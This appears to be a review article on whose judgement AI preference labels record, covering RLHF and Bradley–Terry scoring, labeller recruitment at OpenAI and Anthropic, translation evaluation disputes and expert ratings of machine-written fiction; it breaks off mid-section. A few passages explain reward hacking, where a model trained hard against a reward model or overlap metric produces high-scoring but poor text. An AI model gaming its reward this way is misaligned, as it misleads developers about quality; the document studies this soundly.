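# Expert and Crowdworker Judgement as Sources of Taste in AI Training Data

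## Whose judgement a preference label records

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human opinions of the models' writing. A person reads two outputs and marks the better one, and the developer uses many thousands of these marks to adjust the model. A program can check a sum or run code, but no program or rulebook can certify that a paragraph is well written or that a translation has kept the tone of the original. Taste is the ability to tell better work from worse when no written rule or checkable answer settles the matter.

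A preference label records the taste of the person who gave it. Crowdworkers are people without training in the field they judge, whom developers recruit through online platforms for short paid tasks. Developers choose expert annotators, such as editors, novelists, poets and professional translators, for their training or practice in the field. Researchers who compare the two groups often use general readers, meaning readers without professional literary training, in place of crowdworkers. Experts usually cost more and are harder to find, so a developer needs a reason to prefer them. Whether there is one depends on how much the two groups differ and on what the developer wants the label to record.

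### From a choice to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic way to train a model on such choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. A developer starts with a model that can already answer questions. People then compare outputs, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any new output. Finally, the first model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

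Preference training differs from ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model further to reproduce chosen texts piece by piece. A preference label compares two whole responses and records only which one the labeller preferred, not why, or what a still better response would look like. RLHF is now one of several training stages. In Lambert's description of current practice, a newer method that rewards answers for passing a check is used for mathematics and other checkable tasks. Taste falls under preference training, which Lambert says deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

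A single entry in a set of preference data holds a prompt, two responses and a mark against one of them. To get from a pile of marks to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of texts A and B. Equal scores give each text an even chance of being chosen, and the probability that A is chosen approaches 1 as its score rises further above B's. An exercise in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chosen response a score of 3.0 and the rejected one 1.2. The gap is 1.8, so the predicted probability of that choice is 1/(1 + exp(−1.8)), or about 86%. During training, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the labeller's choice. The penalty is about 0.15 if the labeller picked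 the higher-scoring response. It is about 1.95 if the labeller picked the other one, and the training step then moves the two scores closer together. Over many comparisons, these adjustments fit the scores, as closely as the model allows, to how often people chose one sort of text over another.

Scores of 103.0 and 101.2 would have given the same 86%, because the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A score of 3.0 therefore ranks a response against others to the same prompt, but does not show whether any of them is good. The same work warns that scores are extrapolations wherever the labelled pairs give no coverage, and that data in which every rejected response is obviously bad may teach only coarse distinctions. The same applies to prose, since a reward model has not been trained to tell a competent paragraph from a fine one if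 competent paragraphs beat gibberish in every training pair.

The reward model only approximates the judgement of the people who made the choices, so a language model trained hard to raise its score can end up producing text that scores well but that people do not rate highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Bista calls this penalty the "trust region" of RLHF, because it keeps the model close to the language it learned in earlier training, but still advises developers to check the result against fresh human judgements. Some developers skip the reward model and use methods such as direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model's own probabilities but still trains on the same choices by the same people.

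### The first labellers

The three-step recipe took its standard form with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a team of about 40 contractors recruited through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. A screening test measured how well candidates recognised and handled sensitive prompts, and how often they agreed with the researchers. The screening did not consider literary training, although open-ended generation made up about 46% of the customer prompts in the reward model's data, and one of the paper's illustrative prompts is a request for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach.

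The contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A second group from the same vendors, whom OpenAI neither screened nor used for training data, agreed among themselves about 77% of the time and preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from four-fifths of the labellers, accuracy was 72.4% for those labellers and only slightly lower, 69.6%, for the rest. So the reward models had learned more than individual quirks, at least among people from those two vendors. To save money, OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons.

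Anthropic, another AI developer, chose its labellers differently that year. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited crowdworkers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and others through Upwork. The workers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, and did not filter them by whether their choices agreed with anyone else's. Instead, they spot-checked the workers' writing, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve as well as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

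When Bai and colleagues vetted their Mechanical Turk workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Each choice came from one worker, the person holding the conversation, so any pooling of opinion happened in the reward model, which fitted one set of scores to everyone's choices. Those scores predicted the workers' choices well, at close to the rates the formula implies. From this the researchers concluded that users would prefer the trained model at a predictable rate if the crowdworkers represented those users well. The scores were less accurate on pairs in which both replies scored high, where taste matters most. The researchers offer several reasons, including that telling good samples apart may take more ability.

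In that project, Anthropic hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gives high-quality, honest help, and then asked crowdworkers to compare the writers' replies with the model's. The crowdworkers preferred the model's replies about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution because they doubt that the test represents real-world tasks. The result could also mean either that the model wrote better replies than the professionals or that the crowdworkers cared little for what the professionals did better, and more data of the same kind would not settle which.

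### Three roles for an annotator

The labellers' work dates from 2022, and developers now also hire writers and other professionals, but neither project had fully decided what it was paying people for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement, giving evidence, and exercising authority. Each role leads to a different hiring policy when the target is taste.

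An annotator who extends the designers' judgement labels cases that the designers don't have time to look at. A label is good if the designers would have given it, and they may overrule any that isn't. Neither experts nor crowdworkers are inherently better suited to this role. If a company wants brisk, friendly prose, it needs people who can recognise it, and a crowdworker with clear instructions and some worked examples may do this more dependably than a novelist with firm views of her own. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, since they drafted the instructions and answered questions about edge cases. When choosing annotators, they counted it against a candidate if the two sides agreed less than 75% of the time.

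Evidence is worth having when the annotators know something that the designers do not, and what they need to know depends on the subject. On a matter of fact they need credentials, such as experience or expertise, and a developer may leave out people who lack them. If one story really is better than another, in ways that training helps a reader to notice, the developer should ask experts. If the evidence instead concerns what some community likes, the developer needs a representative sample of its readers, and a novelist's opinion counts the same as anyone else's. A publisher's editor might still help by predicting what readers will enjoy, but the readers' responses would show whether the editor was right. Coyne reads Anthropic's project as evidence-gathering, because the researchers let the workers interpret the concepts and picked those workers for the quality of their conversation.

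Annotators with authority settle a question because of who they are, as a jury or a legislature does, rather than because of what they know. They have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have agreed to be bound by their judgement. A panel of editors, however expert, would have no authority to set the prose style of a system that millions of people use. Most crowds would also lack it, since the people who sign up to a labelling platform are not a random sample of the public.

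For style, Coyne recommends the first role, possibly with some evidence about customers mixed in. Coyne argues that no objective fact decides whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and that the company has a right to choose how its own product talks. That seems right for the choice of tone, but it covers less of the question of taste. A company that has settled on a neutral tone still has to tell good neutral prose from bad, and the right to decide does not give it that ability. Coyne allows an exception that fits this case better. If the designers' own preference is for outputs to meet some outside standard, they should select annotators for their skill at tracking that standard. Even if a company regards every label as an extension of its own wishes, it should hire good editors if it wants prose a good editor would approve, or ask its customers if it wants prose they enjoy.

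Annotators seldom learn which of these jobs they have. InstructGPT's labellers had instructions to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne observes that a labeller could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or the labeller's own view. A question such as "Which of these is better written?" is ambiguous in the same way. An annotator may answer for herself, for the imagined client or for readers in general, and nobody can tell from the dataset which she did.

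### Agreement, noise and shared bias

If labels extend the designers' judgement or report a fact, disagreement between annotators means that somebody has made a mistake. If they report what a population likes, disagreement is part of the finding. Researchers on taste usually measure it in either case, and the common measure is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

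kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means full agreement. Cohen's version handles two raters and Fleiss' version handles more. The correction for chance can be large. If two editors each accept 90% of manuscripts at random, they will both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they agree on 82% but have a kappa of 0. When raters choose between two texts in random order, chance agreement is 50%, assuming no ties. On that basis, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which corresponds to about 0.26.

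Errors in labels are either noise or shared bias, and kappa does not reliably separate the two. Noise differs from rater to rater, as when one is tired and another misreads a line, and it cancels out over many labels. A shared bias does not cancel out, because it shifts everyone's labels in the same direction. Bista lists two familiar examples, preferring longer answers because they look more helpful and preferring fluent, confident answers that are wrong. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that ambiguous guidelines can also introduce systematic bias, as well as low-quality feedback.

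Anthropic's data show signs of both averaged-out noise and shared bias. On about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if fitting many people's choices had averaged away some of their noise. The sample is small, and Bai and colleagues suspected that it was a poor one. They also report that workers often preferred replies with broken web links. In a separate test, their reward model gave the wrong reply a much higher score on three items, each time placing a thorough, sophisticated-sounding reply with misleading content above a plain admission of ignorance. A preference for polish shared by the workers would explain these errors, but so would the researchers' own suggestion that people had written the test replies, while the reward model had trained only on text from models.

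Suppose one of two texts is better, and each crowd rater, deciding independently, picks it 60% of the time. A majority of 25 raters is then right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Condorcet's jury theorem describes this effect, known as the wisdom of the crowd. Now suppose the worse text has a superficial appeal that misleads most people, so each rater picks the better one only 40% of the time. A majority of 25 is then right about 15% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%, so adding raters makes the wrong answer nearly certain. Three experts who are each right 75% of the time reach 84% by majority, which is about as good as 25 crowd raters in the first case and far better than any number of them in the second.

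The same thing happens in a reward model without any vote. If the better text wins 40% of its comparisons with the worse one, the Bradley–Terry formula scores it about 0.4 lower, and training against that score consistently favours the worse kind of text, however narrow the original margin. This can happen even when the crowd is right on average. If raters are right 70% of the time on four pairs out of five, and 20% of the time on the fifth, where the worse text is showier, the average rater is right 60% of the time. A majority vote among many such raters gets nearly all of the first four right and nearly always misses the fifth, so its accuracy levels off at 80% however many raters the developer adds. Adding a handful of experts to the crowd would change little, since the crowd would outvote them.

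Kappa can't distinguish raters who usually pick the better text from raters who usually pick the worse one. If raters judge independently and each picks the better text 90% of the time, any two of them agree on 82% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.64. Both figures are the same if each rater picks the better text only 10% of the time. The three experts in the example, at 75% each, would have a kappa of only 0.25.

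All these figures depend on someone having already settled which text is better. A reference outside the panel can settle this for a medication dose, but for two short stories the reference is usually somebody's verdict, so the accuracy figures depend on whose verdict it is. If the votes from the unfavourable case stay the same but the text that most crowd raters chose counts as the better one, each crowd rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 crowd raters is right about 98% of the time, and a majority of the three experts is right about 16% of the time.

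## Machine translation judged by crowdworkers and by professional translators

Unlike a short story, a translation has a source text, so anyone who reads both languages can check a verdict against it. By 2018, machine translation was good enough that the choice of raters affected whether a system appeared to match human translators.

### The dispute over human parity

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English, meaning that raters' scores for the machine's translations and for human translations did not differ significantly. The raters were bilingual crowdworkers, who scored single sentences from 0 to 100 in random order. About half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing.

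In *Attaining the Unattainable* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues repeated the comparison with two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers who had no translation qualifications. The raters worked through news stories in order and could see the neighbouring source sentences. They ranked three English versions of each sentence: Microsoft's human translation, its system's output and Google Translate's. On stories originally written in Chinese, the professionals placed the human translation well above Microsoft's system, at 2.25 against 1.20 on a scale calculated from the rankings. The researchers' scores of 1.32 and 0.94 did not differ significantly. Agreement was low in both groups, but the professionals' kappa of 0.254 was nearly twice the researchers' 0.130.

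The raters were only part of the problem with Microsoft's claim. Toral and colleagues reanalysed the crowdworkers' original scores for the sentences first written in Chinese and found that the crowdworkers, too, had rated the human translation significantly higher. The easier half of the test had hidden this difference.

The 2019 contest at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, led to similar claims. A Facebook system appeared to match human translators at translating from English into Russian and from German into English, and to beat them from English into German. Crowdworkers had supplied about two-thirds of the judgements, and machine translation researchers had supplied the rest. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) retested these claims on about 300 sentences per direction, with judgements from eight translators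 and six non-translators who knew the source language well.

Expertise had a less consistent effect this time. For translation into Russian, translators and non-translators both significantly preferred the human version, so the claim failed with both groups. For translation into German, neither group had a significant preference, which was consistent with parity but did not support machine superiority. The groups clearly differed only on translation from German into English. The two translators preferred the human translation that had competed in the contest, while the only non-translator chose the machine's version 66% of the time and the human one 19%. The translators also found no significant difference between the machine's version and a second human translation, so their verdict depended on which human translation was used for comparison.

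Toral asks whether parity should count if ordinary users, most of whom are not translators, see no difference. It might count for a developer who wants to know what readers enjoy. But most readers of a translation cannot read the original, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that the translation has the same meaning.

### Marking errors one by one

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected far more data and asked professionals to identify the errors in each translation. They used ten translations of each of two news test sets from WMT 2020, one English to German (1,418 segments of one or more sentences) and one Chinese to English (2,000 segments). Humans produced three of the German translations and two of the English ones. The rest came from leading translation systems and a few other systems chosen for variety.

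Their method adapted Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for describing translation errors. A professional translator reads the translation beside its source, with the whole document available, and highlights up to five errors in a segment. Each error gets a type, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. Major errors may mislead the reader, while minor ones are noticeable but leave the meaning intact. The marks then become a penalty:

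segment score = 5 × major errors + minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

A segment with one misleading mistranslation and one awkward phrase scores 6. A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out its errors scores 25, the maximum. The researchers tried several weights for major errors and chose 5 because it separated the systems well and kept the ranking stable. Six professionals worked on each language pair, without knowing which system had produced each text, and three of them marked each segment.

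The professional translators ranked the human translations first in both directions. Into German, the two ordinary human translations averaged 0.75 and 0.91 penalty points, against 2.02 for the best machine. From Chinese into English, the human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62, against 5.03 for the best machine. Among nine Chinese-to-English translations, WMT's own raters had placed the only human one last and a system from the company DiDi second. The professional translators, using MQM, placed that human translation second of ten and DiDi's system ninth. Freitag and colleagues describe the correlation between the two sets of system scores as low for German and negative for Chinese.

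Those WMT ratings are not a clean test of crowdworkers. The German raters were researchers and translators. The Chinese raters were crowdworkers, but they compared each output with a reference translation instead of the source. Freitag and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers and a separate pool of professionals to rate the same segments on a single scale from 0 to 6, with the source and the full document in view. Their published scores can be used to count how many pairs of translations each group ranked in the same order as the MQM annotators.

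| Raters and method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT raters, 0–100 scale | 29 of 45 pairs | 18 of 36 pairs |
| Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | 41 of 45 pairs | 27 of 45 pairs |
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 44 of 45 pairs | 44 of 45 pairs, with one tie |

The crowdworkers did well on German and poorly on Chinese, where chance alone would give about half. They also understated the differences between translations. In German, they gave the best human version 5.31 and the best machine version 5.11, a gap of 0.20. On the same scale, the professionals gave 5.16 and 3.95, a gap six times as wide. From Chinese, the crowdworkers scored one machine slightly above both human translations, while the professionals scored both human translations higher.

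### Expertise, method or context

The professionals' simple ratings showed a difference of 1.21 points between human and machine translation on a seven-point scale. That is not a small gap, although Freitag and colleagues conclude that only the MQM labels revealed a large one. These professionals marked no errors and saw the same documents as the crowdworkers, yet they ranked every human translation above the machine translations. So neither error marking nor document context can explain why they differed from the crowd.

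MQM separated systems of similar quality more clearly than the professionals' simple ratings did, and it required raters to justify low scores. The two methods' system averages matched almost perfectly, but their scores for individual segments correlated at only about 0.5. The weaker correlation matters for a reward model because it learns from judgements of individual texts.

Training is still not the only possible cause. Professionals gave three ratings per segment and crowdworkers gave one, and eight of the Chinese crowd's ten averages were within 0.12 points of each other, so noise could have changed the order of some of them. Noise is a poor explanation for the narrow gap in German, where each average was based on over a thousand ratings. But crowdworkers who skimmed the text and clicked a high number would produce the same pattern as crowdworkers who read it carefully and missed the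 errors, so the results could reflect a lack of care or a lack of skill.

Expert raters need to see enough of a text for their expertise to be useful. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) reused Microsoft's data and asked professional translators which version better conveyed the source. For isolated sentences, the translators chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%. The difference was not significant, and Microsoft's crowdworkers had found no significant difference either. For whole articles, the translators chose the human translation 52% of the time and the machine one 37%, which was a significant difference. In one article, the system had called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next, a mistake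 that is hard to spot in either sentence alone.

Crowdworkers' leniency is usually explained by saying that non-translators miss subtle errors and accept text that reads smoothly. There is decent evidence that they miss errors. Toral and colleagues cite an earlier project covering 11 languages, in which crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little when asked to edit them. In their own data, one human translation misspelled Los Angeles and dropped the word "history" from a description of a library event. Both professionals ranked it below Microsoft's machine translation, while two of the three non-experts rated the two translations equally good. These non-experts overlooked a human's mistakes, which suggests that their leniency did not come from a preference for machine translation. Overlooking errors still favours whichever side makes more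 of them, and in these tests that was usually the machine.

The second half is weaker. One of the German human translations was a paraphrase, in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could. The professionals rated it above every machine, but the crowdworkers put it fifth and WMT's raters put it last. Freitag and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards literal translations, which are easy to check against the source. That is a shared bias, but it is different from a preference for fluency.

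### From professional labels to metrics and rewards

Automatic metrics are programs that score translations, often by comparing them with a human reference. Older metrics count overlapping words, while learned metrics use a trained language model to compare meaning or predict a rating. Freitag and colleagues compared the metrics entered at WMT 2020 with the professionals' MQM rankings, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across machine systems, the metrics' average tau was 0.64 for German and 0.44 for Chinese, and almost all of them matched the professionals' ranking more closely than WMT's human ratings did.

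The paper presents this as metrics outperforming crowdworkers, but it compares the metrics with WMT's ratings. The crowdworkers who used the 0–6 scale ordered 19 of the 21 pairs of German systems as the professionals did, a tau of 0.81, which is higher than the average metric's. For Chinese they agreed with the professionals on 16 of 28 pairs, a tau of 0.14, which is lower than the average metric's. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the list, the metrics' average tau dropped to 0.12 for German and 0.16 for Chinese, largely because the metrics did not score the human translations higher than the machine ones.

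Developers could depend less on crowd ratings by training metrics on professionals' labels, as Rei and colleagues did in 2020 with COMET. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe two recent examples from Google, both built on an open language model and fine-tuned on public WMT data. MetricX-25 predicts the score that human annotators would give. GemSpanEval predicts the location, type and severity of errors, so it reproduces part of the reason for a score as well as the score itself.

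Such a metric can also serve as a reward. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that metrics and reward models do the same basic job of scoring a text's quality, although researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other. BLEURT, a learned metric from 2020, was tested at WMT before other researchers tried it as a training reward. Earlier rewards based on word overlap had taught models to produce disfluent text full of high-scoring words. Metrics that compare meaning reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

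The organisers of WMT's 2025 contest warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores may favour systems that generate several translations and use a scoring method to choose among them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT finished first on automatic scores for all but one language pair, but professional annotators rated it considerably lower than the top systems. Most metrics are also developed on WMT's test sets and may be unreliable on other kinds of text, so Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues collected 18,800 human error annotations for *Who Watches the Watchmen*.

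WMT's 2025 human evaluation used only professional annotators. Two language pairs received full MQM. For the others, annotators used a cheaper method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking major and minor errors without naming the type and then giving a score from 0 to 100. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, so the large gap that professionals saw in 2021 no longer holds for every pair. This also suggests that professional raters don't simply favor human translations.

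In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to mark errors in several Japanese translations shown side by side and to score each one. When the translators saw three translations at once, they took 31% less time per segment than when they saw one, and the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. Two machine systems outscored the human translation regardless of how many versions were shown together. WMT (2026) has adopted contrastive ESA scores as the standard for ranking automatic metrics. MQM also remains in use, and the professional annotators in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) followed guidelines adapted from Freitag and colleagues.

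### What carries over to fiction

Much of what the professionals noticed has no equivalent in an original story, because there is no source text to compare it with. In Freitag and colleagues' data, accuracy errors (omissions, additions and mistranslations) account for about two-thirds of the difference between the human and machine penalties in German, and over 70% in the Chinese test. A rater can find these errors only by looking at the source. Awkward style accounts for about a tenth of the difference in German and less in the Chinese test. Annotators could also record matters of personal preference, but MQM gave these marks a weight of zero, so it was designed to leave out some of what a novelist or an editor would call taste.

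Professionals were less uniform in how they marked style. One of the six German annotators marked few accuracy errors but often used the label for awkward style, while another rarely used that label. Averaging over three annotators evens out such habits in a score for a whole system, but it would be less useful to a developer who wanted to know whether a particular sentence was graceful. WMT's 2025 test included literary texts, but the English one was an amateur story from a fan-fiction archive, and the organisers had chosen kinds of text that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge.

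Läubli and colleagues also asked native English revisers to compare the translations for fluency alone, without the Chinese source, which is the closest any of this evidence comes to a judgement of prose. The revisers preferred the human version both for isolated sentences and for whole articles, choosing it in 99 of the 143 article judgements that were not ties. No untrained readers did the same task, so the result cannot show whether the preference came from professional training or whether any attentive reader would have shared it.

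## Short stories rated by writers, editors and critics

Researchers who built story-writing systems used to depend on crowdworkers too. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that had used Amazon Mechanical Turk to evaluate machine-written stories, puns, metaphors and similar texts. Most often, three workers rated each text, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Thirty-two of the papers did not mention the workers' qualifications, and 35 did not mention their pay.

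The three researchers then tested the method on 200 prompts from a Reddit forum where users write stories from short premises. For each prompt, they took one user's story, cut to 150 words at most, and generated others of similar length with GPT-2, a 2019 language model they had fine-tuned on the forum's stories. Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rated the stories for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and enjoyment. The researchers expected the human stories, though written by amateurs, to score higher than GPT-2's on all four measures.

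The teachers' ratings distinguished the human stories from GPT-2's, but the workers' ratings did not when each worker saw one story at a time. This held even when the researchers admitted only workers from English-speaking countries with at least 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 90%. When workers saw a human story and a machine story for the same prompt together, they scored the human stories significantly higher. Karpinska and colleagues think the comparison helped workers calibrate their ratings, since someone who has read only GPT-2's stories may not realise how much better a story could be.

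RLHF labellers usually see two responses at once, so this result casts more doubt on crowd ratings than on crowd preferences. But distinguishing a human-written story from one by GPT-2 is easy, so it does not show that crowdworkers can pick the better of two competent stories.

Some of the workers had barely read the texts. Mechanical Turk's timer overstates working time because people open several tasks at once, so the researchers measured the time between submissions instead. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story had actually averaged 22, with a median of 13, about a quarter of the time the fastest teacher took. Excluding workers with a median below 40 seconds removed about 42% of the ratings. On one day's data, it also raised the average coherence score of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33. *STORIUM* (2020) reports the same problem with longer stories. Workers'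 agreement was very low even on fluency, and their completion times showed that most had not read the context. As with the translation ratings, the gap between crowdworkers and experts partly reflects how carefully each group read.

The task was hard even for teachers who read carefully. They took longer to rate GPT-2's stories than human ones, and agreed less about them. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes a repeat of the test, in which three teachers rated 200 human stories and 200 GPT-2 stories in random order. All three clearly preferred the human stories on everything except grammar, where only two did. These teachers were certified to teach English as a second language and had experience correcting essays, which is quite different from literary training. Karpinska and colleagues nevertheless advised researchers to use experts wherever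 possible, and later projects recruited people who write, teach or sell fiction.

### Fourteen questions about a story

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, decided against using crowdworkers, citing the Mechanical Turk results and an estimate that 33–46% of crowdworkers were by then using language models to do their tasks. They instead used the Consensual Assessment Technique, a method from creativity research that treats the collective judgement of experts in a field as the most valid measure of creative work in it. The experiment therefore assumes that the experts' verdict is the standard and does not test it.

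Eight writers and teachers of writing suggested 126 ways to assess a short story. The researchers reduced these to 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending feels earned, whether the story avoids clichés and whether it has a level of meaning beneath the surface. They grouped the questions under four headings from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, an established psychological test. A story's score is the number of questions an expert answers "yes".

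The researchers chose 12 New Yorker stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words, by authors including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 summarised each plot in one sentence, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from the summary. The models' drafts tended to be too short, so the researchers had the models expand them to within 200 words of the original's length. Ten new experts read the 48 stories, four at a time, without knowing who had written them. Four taught creative writing, two were literary agents and four were writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). Three experts judged each story and explained every answer in writing, which took about half an hour and cost about $20 per story.

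| Question, with percentage of yes answers | New Yorker | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Experts' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable setting | 94.4 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 0.33 |
| Free of clichés | 91.7 | 19.4 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.40 |
| Meaning beneath the surface | 88.9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| Original form | 63.9 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| Developed characters | 61.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
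| Average of all 14 questions | 84.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 8.7 | 0.41 |

On average, a New Yorker story passed about 12 of the 14 tests and a story by Claude or GPT-4 passed about four. The experts also ranked the four stories in each group, and put the New Yorker story first 89% of the time. The models came closest to the New Yorker stories on setting, pacing and coherence, and were furthest behind on subtext. One expert complained that characters in the machine stories explained their situations and feelings to each other in full, and several noticed meaningless metaphors.

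A kappa of 0.41 is usually called moderate agreement, but the pass rates suggest that the experts agreed mainly about the source of a story. Experts who answered yes at the rates in the table, regardless of which New Yorker or GPT-4 story they were reading, would reach a kappa of 0.65 on the question about meaning beneath the surface. The actual experts reached 0.66. Across all 14 questions, the same calculation gives an average of about 0.40, compared with the published 0.41. One clear exception is originality of theme, where the experts' kappa was 0.66 and the calculation gives 0.43. So the experts agreed that New Yorker stories were better than machine ones, but there is little sign that they agreed on which of two GPT-4 stories was better. Developers who collect preference data often need that second kind of agreement, because both responses in a pair may come from the same model.

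Chakrabarty and colleagues also asked the three models to judge the stories. For each question, a model first listed the relevant parts of the story, such as details that appeal to each of the senses, and then reasoned to an answer. The average kappa between a model's answers and the majority view of the three experts was 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude. GPT-4 did best on clichés, at 0.31. A judge that said yes to every New Yorker story and no to every other story would have scored well above zero, so the models failed to detect even the difference on which the experts agreed most.

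OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all three models, so neither the pass rates nor the judging results describe current systems. The ratings have remained useful for longer, and other researchers have tested reward models on them. The comparison was also uneven. The New Yorker's editors had picked the human stories from everything its writers sent in, while each model got a one-sentence plot taken from someone else's story. The researchers considered adding stories by amateurs but decided this would be too expensive and too hard to define. They also warn that their questions may reflect a Western, "highbrow" idea of fiction. For instance, an experimental story could lose marks for deliberately not balancing scene and summary.

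### A novelist against GPT-4

In *Pron vs Prompt*, Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024) gave the same task to GPT-4 and Patricio Pron, a prize-winning novelist whom the magazine Granta had named among the best young writers in Spanish. Each invented 30 film titles, then wrote synopses of about 600 words for all 60. Pron wrote in Spanish, and GPT-4 wrote one version in Spanish and another in English. Six critics and literary scholars rated the texts from 0 to 3 on qualities such as originality of style, attractiveness and whether the author had a recognisable voice. All six read Pron's texts, while three read GPT-4's Spanish texts and the other three read its English ones.

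Pron scored higher than GPT-4 on every quality. His texts averaged 1.94 for creativity, about twice GPT-4's score. For originality of style he averaged 1.70, against 0.63 for GPT-4 in English and 0.36 in Spanish. GPT-4 received the top mark for creativity 11 times, but never from two experts for the same text.

The experts also rated overall creativity separately, which helps show what they meant by the word. Marco and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores, in which originality of style and originality of theme each had a weight of 0.33, attractiveness of style 0.18 and attractiveness of theme 0.15. Greater attractiveness therefore added about half as much to a synopsis's creativity rating as an equal increase in originality.

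GPT-4 wrote better under Pron's titles than under its own. Its scores rose by 57% for originality of style and by 45% for whether a text belonged in an anthology. Both increases were statistically significant, but the rise in overall creativity was not. Pron did slightly better on some qualities with GPT-4's titles, which he disliked and tried to take "in completely different directions". The critics were therefore partly rewarding a novelist's choice of subject when they scored GPT-4's texts, but a label based only on the finished text attributes all of its quality to the model.

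The experts did not know who had written each text, but the blinding was imperfect. GPT-4 wrote all the English texts, so the three bilingual scholars could have used the language as a clue, although on average they guessed authorship no better than the others. All the experts became better at spotting GPT-4 as they read more. Once a critic recognises a writer's habits, it is hard to tell whether a low mark reflects the text itself or the critic's having seen the same habits 40 times before.

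Marco and colleagues describe their contest as a test against one top writer on one kind of text. The version they used, GPT-4 Turbo, is now outdated, as are the models in *Art or Artifice?* They also point out that critics and audiences always judge a creative work separately, and that they collected only the critics' judgements. They asked each expert whether general readers would agree, but an expert's guess is a poor substitute for readers' own judgements.

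### Very short stories in Spanish

In a newer project, *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025) did recruit both kinds of reader. They studied microfiction, stories under 300 words that leave much of the plot for the reader to fill in. They based their 15-item questionnaire on the reports that publishers commission on unsolicited manuscripts. Ten items are rated from 1 to 5, including whether the story has more than one interpretation, whether it uses language in an original way and whether the reader would give it as a present.

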